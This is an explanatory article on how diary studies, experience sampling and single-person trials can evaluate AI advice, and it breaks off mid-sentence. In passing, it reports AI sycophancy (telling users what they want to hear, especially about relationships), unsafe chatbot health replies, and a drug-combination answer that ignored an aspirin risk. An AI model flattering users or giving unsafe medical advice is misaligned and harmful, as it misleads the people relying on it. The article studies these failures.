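# What Diaries, Experience Sampling and Single-Person Trials Can Show About AI Advice

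## What counts as evidence that AI advice is good

An AI advisor is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a person consults about what to believe or do. Many millions of people now ask such systems about their health, work, money and relationships, and most claims about how the advice turns out rest on those people's own accounts. Psychologists, doctors and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have long had to work with personal accounts and have developed more careful ways to collect them. How much those methods can help evaluate AI advice depends on what the user is reporting.

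Suppose a woman has slept badly for three weeks. She describes the problem to a chatbot, which suggests getting up at the same time every day, giving up coffee after noon and leaving her phone outside the bedroom. Ten days later she feels better and tells her friends that the chatbot fixed her sleep.

She may be right, but she doesn't know whether the bad spell would have ended by itself, and a deadline at work may have passed in the same ten days. She may have followed only part of the plan, keeping to the getting-up time but still drinking coffee. A pharmacy leaflet might have contained the same three suggestions. She may be sleeping no longer than before but worrying about it less, which is a benefit, but a different one. If the real cause is sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, a better week could delay a visit to the doctor. Her friends also hear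 the story because it ended well, and people whose plan failed are less likely to tell theirs.

### Five things a user can report on

Her one sentence to her friends runs together several claims, and she is in a different position to vouch for each.

| What the user reports on | The sleeper's version | Can she observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of the moment | "I felt calmer after the chat" | In part: only she feels it, but the memory fades |
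| Judged quality: how good she says the advice is | "It was a sensible plan" | In part: the opinion is hers, but she may lack the knowledge to test it |
| Advice-following: whether she did what the advice recommended | "I did what it suggested" | In part: she was there, but may forget or round up |
| Outcome: what happened afterwards in the matter | "I sleep better now" | Sometimes |
| Benefit: the outcome with the advice minus the outcome without it, or with another advisor | "The chatbot fixed my sleep" | Never from a single case |

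Surveys mostly cover the top rows of this table. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used a May 2026 YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. The question concerns momentary experience, but people answered from memory and about their experience in general. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey from June 2026, includes a question on judged quality. Of the adults who use chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. Researchers have also measured advice-following, and in one trial 75% of participants reported following an AI's advice.

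Whether a user can see the outcome of AI advice depends on what the advice is about. Someone who follows advice about sleep can count her hours in bed. Someone who moves a pension on a chatbot's suggestion won't know for thirty years whether it was a good decision, and someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassured about a mole may feel fine for a long time.

Benefit is harder to establish because it is the difference between what happened after the advice and what would have happened without it, and the user sees only the first. If a chatbot names a setting that unlocks a frozen phone, and the phone unlocks, the owner can be confident that the advice worked because she knows from other cases that frozen phones rarely unlock themselves just as someone changes a setting. Bad sleep, low mood, back pain and quarrels do come and go by themselves, so improvement after advice is weaker evidence that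 the advice helped. The size of the benefit also depends on what the user would have done otherwise. The same sleep plan might be worth a good deal to someone who would have done nothing, but add nothing for someone who could have asked a sister who is a sleep nurse.

### How people get better without help

The sleeper asked for advice at a bad moment, so she was likely to feel better soon even if the advice did nothing. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. A very bad week usually has some lasting causes and some temporary ones, such as a cold or an argument, and the temporary ones are unlikely to coincide again the next week.

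Regression to the mean can be large. Suppose that a person's distress scores vary around a steady average of 50, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10, and that scores on two dates correlate at 0.6. A correlation of 0 would mean that the earlier score doesn't help predict the later one, and a correlation of 1 that it predicts the later one perfectly. The best prediction of the later score's distance from the average is the earlier score's distance multiplied by the correlation. If people seek advice when they score 70, which is 20 points worse than usual, their predicted score at the next date is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points above average, or 62. On average, they will improve by 8 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, without any advice.

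If the scores follow a normal distribution, the second score scatters around 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8 (the square root of 1 − 0.6²), so about 84 of every 100 people who ask at such a moment will be less distressed next time, even if the advice does nothing. If the advice is harmful and adds 0.3 standard deviations to everyone's distress, about 73 in 100 will still improve. If it helps by the same amount, about 92 will. In all three cases, a large majority could truthfully say that they took the advice and then improved, so such anecdotes are weak evidence that the advice helped.

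The expected recovery depends on the problem and on when the person asks for advice. It usually grows with a longer gap, because the correlation weakens; at a correlation of 0.3 it would be 1.4 standard deviations. Someone who asks out of curiosity in an ordinary week has no bad spell to recover from. The calculation also assumes a steady average, which a mounting debt or a progressive illness does not have. In those cases a user may get good advice, end up worse than before and unfairly blame the advisor.

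### How many people ask

Some users would have recovered without the advice, and because so many people ask, these users produce a very large number of sincere success stories. OpenAI's 2025 usage study counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, and the company's *From asking to doing* (2026) refers to more than 1 billion people. Practical guidance, writing and looking for information are among the leading uses, and outside work people use ChatGPT more for asking than for getting tasks done.

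Health is the best-documented subject. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that, by the company's count, one in four regular users asks a health-care question each week and more than 40 million people ask one every day. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that seven in ten of the health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. If only one in a hundred of those 40 million people asks at a moment as bad as the one in the calculation above, about 340,000 people a day would go on to feel better even if every answer were useless.

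Counts of advice-seeking depend on the definition. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a strict one, counting only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do and leaving out requests for facts or general opinions. The researchers started from a random sample of 1 million conversations with the chatbot Claude in March and April 2026. About 6% qualified, and 76% of those concerned health (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) or personal finance (11%).

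Surveys measure the share of people who use AI for advice, not the share of conversations. YouGov's April survey, *AI Usage* (2026), found that 25% of American respondents had asked AI for advice on a personal matter and 30% for health advice, while half said they would not consider it for a personal matter. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and one in ten uses them for emotional support. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% did so to help decide whether to go to a doctor. For that last group, the alternative to the chatbot may be a professional, so whether the chatbot's advice counts as a benefit depends on what it is compared with.

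The conversations that companies hold are not conclusive evidence either. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom the person would have asked instead, or what the person did afterward.

### What a rating of advice measures

One way around the user's bias is to have other people judge the advice. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Gives Advice*, using 50 posts sampled from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they took the top-voted comment and another highly ranked one, and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, each write a reply. The raters were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personnel staff, fitness trainers and counsellors. Each rater read two posts with four replies apiece, without knowing who or what had written them, scored every reply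 on six statements (for instance, that it was likely to be effective) and ranked each set of four from best to worst.

The raters placed both models above even the top-voted human comments. The gap widened when they re-ranked the replies by long-run benefit, imagining that the person followed the advice for several months. They preferred the AI replies even though they often guessed correctly which ones came from AI.

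Those are strong results for judged quality, and hiding the source removed one obvious bias. But the raters were onlookers who hadn't written the posts, and nobody tried the advice. Even when raters ranked the advice by long-run benefit, they were predicting what would happen. Kumar and colleagues say that they measured perceived quality and preference, not changes in behaviour or well-being, and they call for field trials to measure those changes.

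Their follow-up experiment is another reason for caution. Another 49 raters compared human comments and GPT-4o replies after an AI model had revised them, in some versions using feedback from the first group of raters. They most often chose human comments revised without that feedback as best overall, but put both revised versions of the GPT-4o replies ahead for long-term benefit. Length may also have affected the ratings. The original GPT-4o replies in this experiment averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments 113, and a longer reply can look more thorough whether or not it is more useful to the person acting on it.

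AI advice looks worse when raters judge its safety instead of its quality. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their full chat histories. They found 15,555 conversations about health and had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, score the safety of the replies. About one in five of these conversations contained at least one reply that the model scored as unsafe.

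Comparing this figure with the 5% of American users who find chatbot health information unhelpful does not show that users are fooled, because the two figures come from different countries and measure different things. Both can easily be right. If a piece of bad dosage advice injures one person in fifty, the other forty-nine have nothing to complain about. The safety scores were also produced by a program, not a clinician. One of the two researchers read 400 of the conversations and could name a concrete fault in all 128 that the program had marked as high-risk, but this does not show how many bad replies the program missed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores as a measure of risk, not of harm that occurred, so neither the scores nor the Reddit ratings show what happened to the people who got the advice.

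### The user as witness

Often only the user can say whether a pain has eased, or whether it has become easier to talk to a brother after years of silence. The answer to some questions, such as whether it was right to leave a job, depends partly on what the person wanted from life. Outside judges do worse without this knowledge. In the safety study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the replies scored again with a profile of what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations, and about one in four of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated unsafe for that user. A fasting plan that suits most adults, for example, can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. On this view, a researcher who dismisses first-person accounts as anecdote discards the best information available.

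The opposing view is that even honest witnesses are often wrong about causes. Regression to the mean misleads even people who remember everything correctly. Memory adds errors, and people misjudge even things a clock could measure, as software developers did when estimating how much time AI tools had saved them. An advisor can also win approval by telling people what they want to hear. Anthropic found this behavior, which AI researchers call sycophancy, in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Those figures come from the company's own automatic grader, and the rate on relationships fell by half in a later model. Still, an outsider can rarely check a user's account of a relationship, and the user may approve of the advice partly because it blamed the other person.

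The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns what the person felt, did and saw happen, and the second concerns why it happened. A user can report accurately how she slept but misjudge what improved her sleep. Researchers therefore need her to record her experience before her memory of it changes, in bad weeks as well as good ones. They also need a comparison that does not depend on her opinion about causes. Three established methods meet these needs to different degrees.

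In a diary study, participants repeatedly record their experiences over days or weeks of ordinary life. The sleeper might write down each evening what she had asked the chatbot, what she did in response and how she had slept the night before. The diary would then include her failures as well as her successes, but it alone would not show how she would have slept without the plan.

Experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, uses short questionnaires that people answer several times a day, at or near the moment the questions are about. A phone might prompt a chatbot user at unpredictable times to say how tired she is and whether she has consulted the chatbot since the last prompt. Researchers can then compare her hours with advice to her hours without it, although she still chooses when to ask, and may ask mainly when things are bad.

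An n-of-1 trial removes that choice by experimenting on one person, who switches repeatedly between conditions, ideally in random order. The sleeper could toss a coin each Sunday to decide whether to follow the chatbot's plan or her old routine that week, then compare the two sets of weeks after a few months. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on how badly she has been sleeping, only chance determines which set a bad spell or natural recovery falls in. Over enough weeks, the difference between the sets estimates how much the plan benefits her, as long as the effects of one week don't carry over into the next.

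## Diary studies of people who consult AI

Several research groups have run diary studies with people who consult AI about their health, feelings or relationships. The diaries show clearly how one consultation leads to the next, but they don't reliably show how often people ask or whether the answers were right, mostly because of how researchers chose, paid and questioned the diarists.

### How a diary study works

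The researcher first decides whether participants will make an entry after a particular event, at a set time, or in response to a signal, such as the phone prompts of experience sampling. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) used an event and had people who use AI for emotional support answer 12 questions after each such conversation, either immediately or within a few hours. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), a study of a social platform populated by AI agents, used a set time and sent participants a link to that day's form every morning for a week.

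Each trigger has a weakness. If the woman with bad sleep wrote an entry after every chatbot conversation, the diary would record the suggestions and her opinion of them, but not how she slept afterward. An evening form would record her sleep, but she would be describing a breakfast conversation from memory at ten at night.

Fixed questions make entries comparable from day to day, but they cover only what the researcher thought of in advance. Free text lets participants report things the researcher didn't expect, but it takes more effort, and people tend to write only a line when they are tired. Most studies use both and then interview participants about their entries.

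Diary studies are older than chatbots. John Rieman's *The diary study* (1993) presented them to researchers in human-computer interaction as a way to learn what people did at work, so that laboratory experiments would address problems that came up there. By 2005, people could easily take digital photos and make recordings during the day. Scott Carter and Jennifer Mankoff's *When participants do the capturing*, published that year, distinguished feedback diaries, in which participants answer set questions about an event, from elicitation diaries, in which they capture a photo, a sound or an object and explain it later in an interview.

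Screenshots suit this second kind of diary, and AI advice is easy to capture because the conversation is already on the screen. In *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (2026), people with cardiovascular disease received a reminder at five each afternoon, described how they had read their health data that day and uploaded pictures of their devices' displays. Interviewers then based their questions on those entries. In the study that tested *DiaryHelper* (2024), a tool for recording the context of events, participants went through the past week's entries in order and talked about each one.

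Some researchers use the word "diary" more loosely. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people with AI partners had one week to find screenshots of key moments from the whole relationship, guided by 13 prompts, and received up to $30 depending on how many they answered. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants also searched their old chats and chose which passages to share. The screenshots preserve the exact words, which people would be unlikely to remember. But participants choose the moments long afterwards, sometimes knowing how the relationship ended, so the selection has the weaknesses of any retrospective report.

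Researchers usually analyse the entries by thematic coding. They attach a short label, or code, to each passage relevant to their question, group the codes into themes, and check the themes against the entries. If a theme appears in 18 of 25 diaries, 18 people wrote something that the researchers interpreted that way, but the other seven may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

### Twenty-five patients over four weeks

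The fullest of these studies, *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), followed patients in China for four weeks. The researchers advertised online for people who had a current health problem, expected to see a doctor in person several times in the coming month and had already used AI for health or well-being. Of the 42 people who began, seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten more because their entries were consistently too brief or had too little to do with their health. The remaining 25 had conditions including migraine, stomach trouble, broken legs, diabetes and cancer.

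The patients could use any AI system they liked, and 20 of them used Doubao, a general chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Each day they filled in an online form. If they had consulted an AI system, they recorded which one and why, what role it had played and how it had affected their emotions, and added a link to the conversation or a screenshot. If they had seen a doctor, they described the visit, and if they had consulted both, they compared the advice. If they had consulted neither, they wrote "No consultation today". A researcher followed up with anyone who missed more than three days in a row. After the four weeks, each patient took part in an interview lasting 30 to 90 minutes, partly about particular entries.

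The 25 patients each supplied between 8 and 28 entries that recorded a consultation, 587 in total. Patients had consulted only AI in 478 of these, both AI and a doctor in 80, and only a doctor in 29. Cao and colleagues derived four roles that AI played for the patients from the entries and interviews.

| Role | What patients used AI for | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Deciding what to do and when | A woman with thyroid cancer compared three kinds of surgery before her operation |
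| Informational | Preparing to talk to a doctor | A dental patient arrived with three questions, about crown materials, chewing and discolouration |
| Emotional | Reassurance and company | A young woman who feared being judged for needing a gynaecological check felt encouraged and went |
| Cognitive | Understanding what a doctor had said or left out | Patients asked what the wording of a diagnostic report implied |

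The roles overlap, and they reflect how health care works in China. Appointments in the large public hospitals there often last only a few minutes, and few patients have a family doctor, so people brought the chatbots questions that a nurse or general practitioner might answer elsewhere. All but one of the 25 people asked about diet.

One patient's month shows how a diary can follow a person's changing use of AI, and her reactions to it, in a way a survey can't. She was 21, had a perforated eardrum and made 13 clinic visits, more than anyone else in the study. In her first entry she complained that the AI had made her condition sound very serious by saying that an ear infection could affect the cranial nerves. In her third, she wrote that this warning had sent her straight to the hospital for an ear examination. When a doctor prescribed medicine without saying how to use it, she asked the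 AI about the dose. On day 10 she wanted advice on looking after the ear at home and was annoyed that the AI kept telling her to see a doctor. Two days later it advised her on how to get a definite answer from a doctor who wouldn't give one. In the final interview she compared the AI to a "player", someone who gives the same lines to several lovers.

A questionnaire at the end of the month would have recorded one opinion from her, and it is hard to guess which. The diary records the alarm, the hospital visit and the irritation in the order they occurred.

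### What payment and questions did to the entries

AI appears in 558 of the 587 entries, which means the 25 people consulted AI on about 80% of days over the 28 days. In a survey reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), only 23 of 121 people (19%) asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least daily. The survey is only a rough comparison, because Cao and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were ill and expected to need advice.

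But they also paid $1.50 for each entry that recorded a consultation and nothing for a day without one. A patient who would have asked on ten days anyway could raise her diary pay from $15 to $42 by asking every day, and asking a chatbot a question takes a minute. Everyone who finished got another $10, so on average participants earned about three and a half times as much from their entries as from the completion fee.

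Volpato and colleagues, by contrast, required at least three entries in two weeks and paid participants between £30 and £39, a small range, depending on how many they made. The 24 people who finished made 92 entries, fewer than four each on average, although all of them had said they used AI for emotional support at least weekly. The two studies differ in other ways, but in both, participants made about as many entries as the rules rewarded or required, so neither count is a good estimate of how often people consult AI.

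The introductory session may also have encouraged use. Cao and colleagues told patients which AI systems were available, how to reach them and what they might ask. The woman with the perforated eardrum went on to use eight systems, including all six of the specialised health ones that the researchers list. Another patient, who had used such tools only a few times before she joined, wrote in her 25th entry that talking to the AI now felt like chatting with an old friend. Her change in attitude may be genuine, but the study had asked her to report on her chatbot every day for a month, and keeping a record can itself change behaviour, an effect known as reactivity.

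The questions also influenced the themes. Emotional support was among the functions that patients mentioned most. All 25 acknowledged it, and it came up in more than half of the daily entries. But the form asked every day how the AI had influenced the patient's emotional state. It also asked what role the AI had played in her "health trajectory", which presupposes that it had played one. Patients could still report bad experiences, and some did. One wrote that the day's advice often contradicted the previous day's, and another that rambling answers had left her feeling worse. The variety of emotional effects is therefore believable, but emotional support would probably have come up in fewer entries if the form hadn't asked about emotions.

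The ten exclusions cause a subtler problem, because some people may write little about an AI advisor because it didn't help them much. Dropping people who wrote one-line entries was still reasonable, since such entries are of little use for tracing a patient's course through treatment. But if none of the 17 people who left or were excluded had found any emotional support, the share who did would be 25 out of 42, or 60%, instead of 100%. Similarly, 18 of the 25 said that AI had helped them describe their symptoms to a doctor, which is 72% of the final sample but could be as little as 43% of those who began.

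Even the 42 were not typical patients. Of the 25 who remained, 21 were women, only one was over 30, and all but one had a university degree. They had also volunteered for a study of a technology they already used. We can't tell from this study how a 70-year-old man with heart failure who dislikes chatbots would fare.

The diaries provide little evidence of whether the advice was correct. Cao and colleagues chose not to correct any of it during the four weeks, to keep conditions realistic, and did not have clinicians grade it afterwards. Someone could have graded it from the links and screenshots the patients supplied, much as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model score donated chats. Without that check, a satisfied entry shows only that the patient thought the advice was good. One patient had a fever that blood tests didn't explain. The AI listed many possible causes, she ruled them out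 one by one by herself, and she recovered without learning which it was. Working through the list may have been a sensible use of her time, or she may just have been lucky.

There was also no comparison from which to estimate benefit. A woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy wrote that the AI had helped her tell normal healing from warning signs and had prevented delays in seeking care, but she couldn't know how long she would have waited without it. Diary studies can include a comparison group. Researchers at Microsoft did this with software developers by combining daily diaries with random assignment, but none of the studies of personal advice described here had a comparison group.

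These objections apply much less to the reports of sequences, reasons and conflicts. A payment rule can get people to ask more questions, but it is unlikely to make them invent a disagreement with their doctor. One patient's doctor had recommended red-light and ozone therapy for vaginitis. The AI told her that the treatment was useful, but that one seven-day round was enough and more could damage the tissue. She decided to stop after one round and ask for medication if the doctor wanted more. When she raised this with the doctor, the doctor agreed that the plan was workable. Another patient's doctor wanted to book her surgery that same day because there would be no bed later, and she held off to discuss it with the AI and her family.

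These cases show that patients sometimes overrule doctors on a chatbot's advice, and how they do it. The patient takes the doctor's recommendation home, puts it to the AI and returns with a counter-proposal. One well-documented case is enough to show this. The cases don't show who was right or how often this happens, but a researcher who wanted to measure the frequency could count instances of this sequence.

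### Advice that people try and drop

Capel, Ploderer and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Self-Care with Generative AI Tools*, asked for as little writing as possible, whereas Cao and colleagues asked for a good deal. Their study, led from Edinburgh and Brisbane, had 24 adult participants in Australia who regularly did something for their own well-being, along with five of the researchers. After a workshop on how AI might help, everyone used it for two weeks and made a short entry once a day. They named the activity, included the prompt or a screenshot, rated how accurate and trustworthy the AI's content was, and noted anything worrying or surprising and how they felt afterwards. The researchers feared that longer entries would get in the way of the self-care or never get written. The notes served mainly to jog people's memories in an interview at the end. The reward was a flat $50 voucher,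 so nobody earned more by consulting the AI more.

The most common use was asking for advice, which 22 of the 29 people did, on subjects from sleep schedules to recipes for late pregnancy. People typically asked a question, got an answer and followed up very little. They often tried the suggestion briefly without making it part of their routine. Only five kept returning to the same concern over days or weeks, treating the AI as a sort of coach or confidant. Someone who did breathing exercises on two evenings and then forgot about them would count as having followed AI advice in a yes-or-no survey.

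The diary and interviews also recorded one participant changing her mind about a guided meditation she had an AI tool make for her. It disappointed her at first because she kept hearing her own prompt in it. When she played the same recording later, she had forgotten what she had typed, and it seemed to know her. If a person's opinion of the same advice can change that much, a single rating depends a good deal on when the researcher asks for it.

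Another participant had installed Replika, an AI companion app, to talk over problems she was having with her friends. She didn't notice that she was texting them less until they began asking where she had been. A daily mood score would not have shown this, and might even have risen.

A 19-year-old student used ChatGPT to write stories in which he practised difficult social situations, and gave it intimate details that he was too embarrassed to put in the diary or discuss with the researchers. Capel and colleagues suspect that their warnings about privacy in the opening workshop may also have steered people away from sensitive topics. Diaries therefore probably under-report the conversations in which people confide most. A fuller form wouldn't help, because the student left the details out knowingly.

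Participants found the AI's content largely accurate, which surprised the researchers. Most were using ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old, and they relied on their own judgment to rate it, so the ratings are of little use today for either praising or criticizing AI.

### Entries written late

A diary's main advantage over memory depends on people writing in it at the right time. Researchers long had to trust that they did. In 2002 Arthur Stone and colleagues published an experiment in the *BMJ* that tested this with 80 chronic pain patients, who were to record their pain at three set times a day for 21 days. Some used a handheld computer that time-stamped each entry. The others used paper diaries in binders with light sensors that logged when the binder was open. The researchers had installed the sensors secretly (American Family Physician, 2002).

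The patients with paper diaries handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times. According to the team's fuller report, *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), the sensors confirmed only 11%, counting an entry as punctual if it came within 15 minutes of the set time. That is a strict standard for somebody in pain, but PharmaVoice reported that a window of 90 minutes in all raised the figure only to 20%. The worst finding, which doesn't depend on any window, is that patients never opened the binder on 32% of days but still turned in more than 90% of the cards for those days.

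They had evidently filled them in on other days, which The Psychologist calls hoarding or backfilling. *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care* mentions patients who complete their paper diaries in the car park before the appointment. Most of them probably mean no harm, and someone whose back hurts about the same every day may even reconstruct Tuesday's score fairly well. The order of events is harder to reconstruct. If a researcher wants to know whether a person consults a chatbot because she is anxious or becomes anxious after consulting it, a Monday entry written on Thursday is nearly useless, because by then she has settled on an explanation of how the week went.

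Patients with the handheld computer made 94% of their entries on time. Their device had a clock and features designed to improve compliance, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of replacing paper with a screen alone. A company that sold electronic diaries supported the study in kind, and one of its founders was among the researchers, but this conflict of interest would not easily explain why a binder stayed closed.

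Time stamps reveal late entries but don't prevent them. In a study of Parkinson's disease reported in *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries*, patients used an electronic diary to record their condition for every half-hour of the day. The 18 who used it most reliably made their entries about an hour late on average. Another 15 made theirs about four hours late and missed far more.

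Cao and colleagues collected diary entries through an online form and monitored the submissions, so they would have noticed if a patient had written a month of entries on the last evening. An entry sent at night about a conversation that morning still relies on memory, but the chat history usually shows what the person asked and when. Researchers can therefore check the timing of a consultation even when the person describes it late, which is an advantage over diaries about pain.

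### Researchers who study themselves

Five of the diarists in Capel and colleagues' study were its first five authors, who completed the workshop, diary and interviews before recruiting anyone else. This is close to autoethnography, in which researchers systematically record and analyse their own experience to understand a practice they take part in. A related method is autobiographical design, which Carman Neustaedter and Phoebe Sengers defined in *Autobiographical design in HCI research* (2012) as design research that draws on extensive, genuine use of a system by the people who create it. They advised researchers to start from a real need, get a working system, adjust it quickly, keep records and use the system for a long time.

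These researchers studied themselves, so their accounts may be biased. They knew what the study was looking for and hoped to publish, and each of them is one unusual person. But they could observe events more closely than an interviewer usually can. One of the five asked ChatGPT to act as her triathlon coach and write an 18-week training programme. When she kept missing sessions and asked for help, it suggested training before work. She then found that she couldn't get up early enough and had little motivation to exercise, which was unlike her. She has an autoimmune condition that can cause fatigue, so she went to have it checked. When she later asked about managing the fatigue, ChatGPT advised her to avoid seed oils. She recognised this as a popular health claim and asked for evidence, and ChatGPT cited a single study, which was real.

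The coaching had failed by the usual measures, since she didn't follow the programme, but that failure led her to have her condition checked. She could see the connection only because she had a real reason to train, kept notes and knew her own normal level of energy.

Capel and colleagues then compared their own experience with that of the 24 outsiders, who added three kinds of use that the researchers' diaries had not suggested. As the study went on, the researchers updated the examples they showed in the workshops with uses they had already seen, to inspire more varied ones. This made the list of uses richer, but the number of people counted for each kind of use partly reflects what participants had just seen on a slide.

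Esquire Singapore's *From Hinge Dates to Haircuts, I Let ChatGPT Dictate My Life* (2026) superficially resembles a diary study. The writer asked ChatGPT for advice for a month and committed to following it. The chatbot recommended a French crop, stomach exercises, dating a craftsperson and making friends who would argue back. The haircut was a success, the date went well enough for a second, and the lines for attracting argumentative friends failed at dinner parties.

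The writer is honest about the misses and often perceptive, but the piece settles very little about the advice. The writer hadn't decided beforehand what would count as success, and so treated a compliment on the fringe and an encouraging text message as results when they came. The writer also followed the advice loosely. ChatGPT's exercise plan looked exhausting, so the writer asked for a lazy person's version. ChatGPT said that Alka-Seltzer could be taken with ibuprofen subject to some precautions, which the writer didn't read, although the original Alka-Seltzer contains aspirin and the combination can be risky. Partway through the month OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model, and the writer missed the old one and switched back. At the end, the writer had ChatGPT sum up the experiment.

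Researchers can fall into most of these traps even when they use a diary form. But the form makes it harder to change the question after seeing the answer, and it leaves a dated record that a colleague can dispute. Such a record might have helped explain one result of the writer's month. The writer's mood lifted in the days after the experiment ended, and within a couple of weeks the writer was "in love with the world" and credited talking to people again. But the month had ended with a family holiday in Morocco, and the writer had a second date to look forward to. The writer had started and stopped using the chatbot only once, and other things in the writer's life had changed in between.

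## Experience sampling: asking people at the moment

People who keep diaries mostly choose what to record, and they often choose when to record it, as the pain patients with paper binders did. In experience sampling, the researcher chooses the times by prompting people several times a day, so the ratings cover good hours as well as bad ones. The method is good at recording how people feel, but the results of advice can take weeks to appear.

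### Setting up the prompts

Sending prompts at the same times every day lets participants plan for them, but they may also start composing an answer before the prompt arrives. Random prompts are harder to anticipate, but several may come close together. A common compromise is to divide the day into blocks and send a prompt at a random moment in each. In *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, participants received eight prompts a day for a week, between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., with one in each 105-minute block and at least 30 minutes between prompts.

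Event-triggered prompts follow something the participant does. *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of smokers who start a questionnaire themselves each time they light a cigarette. A sensor can also trigger the questionnaire. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, a study of 626 people in four European countries, an activity tracker triggered one after 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking or running. A phone could trigger one whenever its owner closed a chatbot app.

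What triggers a prompt matters for studying AI advice because many people ask for it only now and then. If someone consults a chatbot twice a week and receives five random prompts a day over 14 waking hours, only about one consultation in three would be followed by a prompt within an hour. A ten-day study would therefore catch roughly one consultation. Event-triggered prompts could catch all of them but would collect no ratings at other times, so a study of AI advice needs both kinds of prompt.

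*Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis* (Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 studies and showed how much these choices vary.

| Design choice | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Length of study | 10 days | 4 to 90 days |
| Prompts per day, where fixed | 5 | 2 to 21 |
| Questions per prompt, where fixed | 13.5 | 2 to 50 |
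| Time allowed to start answering | 30 minutes | 90 seconds to 8 hours |

Someone who answered every prompt in a study with these median values would give almost 700 answers, so researchers keep the questions short and often measure a feeling with a single item. The prompts have a time limit because a participant who answers a two o'clock prompt at ten in the evening is reporting from memory, as she would in a diary.

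### Momentary and remembered experience

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and colleagues used an early form of the method in 1977 to study what adolescents did all day. Later experiments on memory gave researchers a stronger reason to question people during an experience instead of afterward. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people rated their feelings continuously while watching pleasant and unpleasant films, then rated each film as a whole. A weighted average of the ratings at the most intense moment and at the end predicted the overall rating well. Length had no separate effect, even though one version of each film was three times as long as the other. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman extended the finding to patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy.

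This could distort a report on advice. Suppose the woman who sleeps badly rates her tiredness each day from 0 to 10. In an ordinary week she gives a 5 every day. In a week on the chatbot's plan she gives 3, 3, 9, 3, 3, 3 and 6, so her average falls from 5 to 4.3. But if she remembers each week as the midpoint between its worst day and its last day, she will remember the ordinary week as a 5 and the week on the plan as a 7.5, and she will say that the plan made her more tired.

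The way an experience ends can also make people remember it as better than it was. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), doctors extended the procedure for a random half of 682 patients by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did, even though theirs had lasted longer. People may likewise remember a muddled chatbot conversation as better if it ends with a warm paragraph, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from the colonoscopy trial.

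The remembered version probably has more influence than the woman's average rating on whether she asks the chatbot again or recommends it to a friend. But a researcher who wants to know how her days went needs the ratings from those days.

### Reconstructing the day

The day reconstruction method is a cheaper alternative. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, give each a short name and then answer questions about how they felt during it. They do this in one sitting, and the study doesn't interrupt the day they describe.

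In *Assessing Users’ Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, Cobb and Gross summarise earlier studies that compared reconstructed feelings with momentary ratings and had mixed results. In one, working women's reconstructed feelings followed much the same course over the day as their momentary ratings, although the two agreed better on averages than on particular times. In another, the reconstructions missed detailed changes in fatigue and mood. A third group of researchers concluded that, for many common purposes, it wasn't safe to assume that the two methods give the same information.

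Cobb and Gross ran their own comparison with 17 people, who described 157 episodes from one day. Episodes averaged 80 minutes among people who took notes when a phone prompted them and 110 minutes among those who wrote nothing down until the next day, perhaps because the second group merged or forgot short episodes. This is weak evidence. The reported significance level (p = 0.029) is consistent with a test that treats all 157 episodes as independent, although each person supplied about nine. Even the prompted group answered the questions about their feelings the next day, so the study compares ways of taking notes more than ways of measuring mood.

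Reconstruction is probably good enough to find out when in the day people ask a chatbot for advice and what they were doing at the time, especially if they can check their chat history. But it is a poor way to measure how their mood changed from one hour to the next.

### Comparing each person with herself

Researchers who have collected the ratings can make two different comparisons. They can ask whether people who consult AI a lot feel worse than people who rarely do, or whether a given person feels better after consulting it than at other times. The answers can point in opposite directions, and the standard statistical model keeps them apart:

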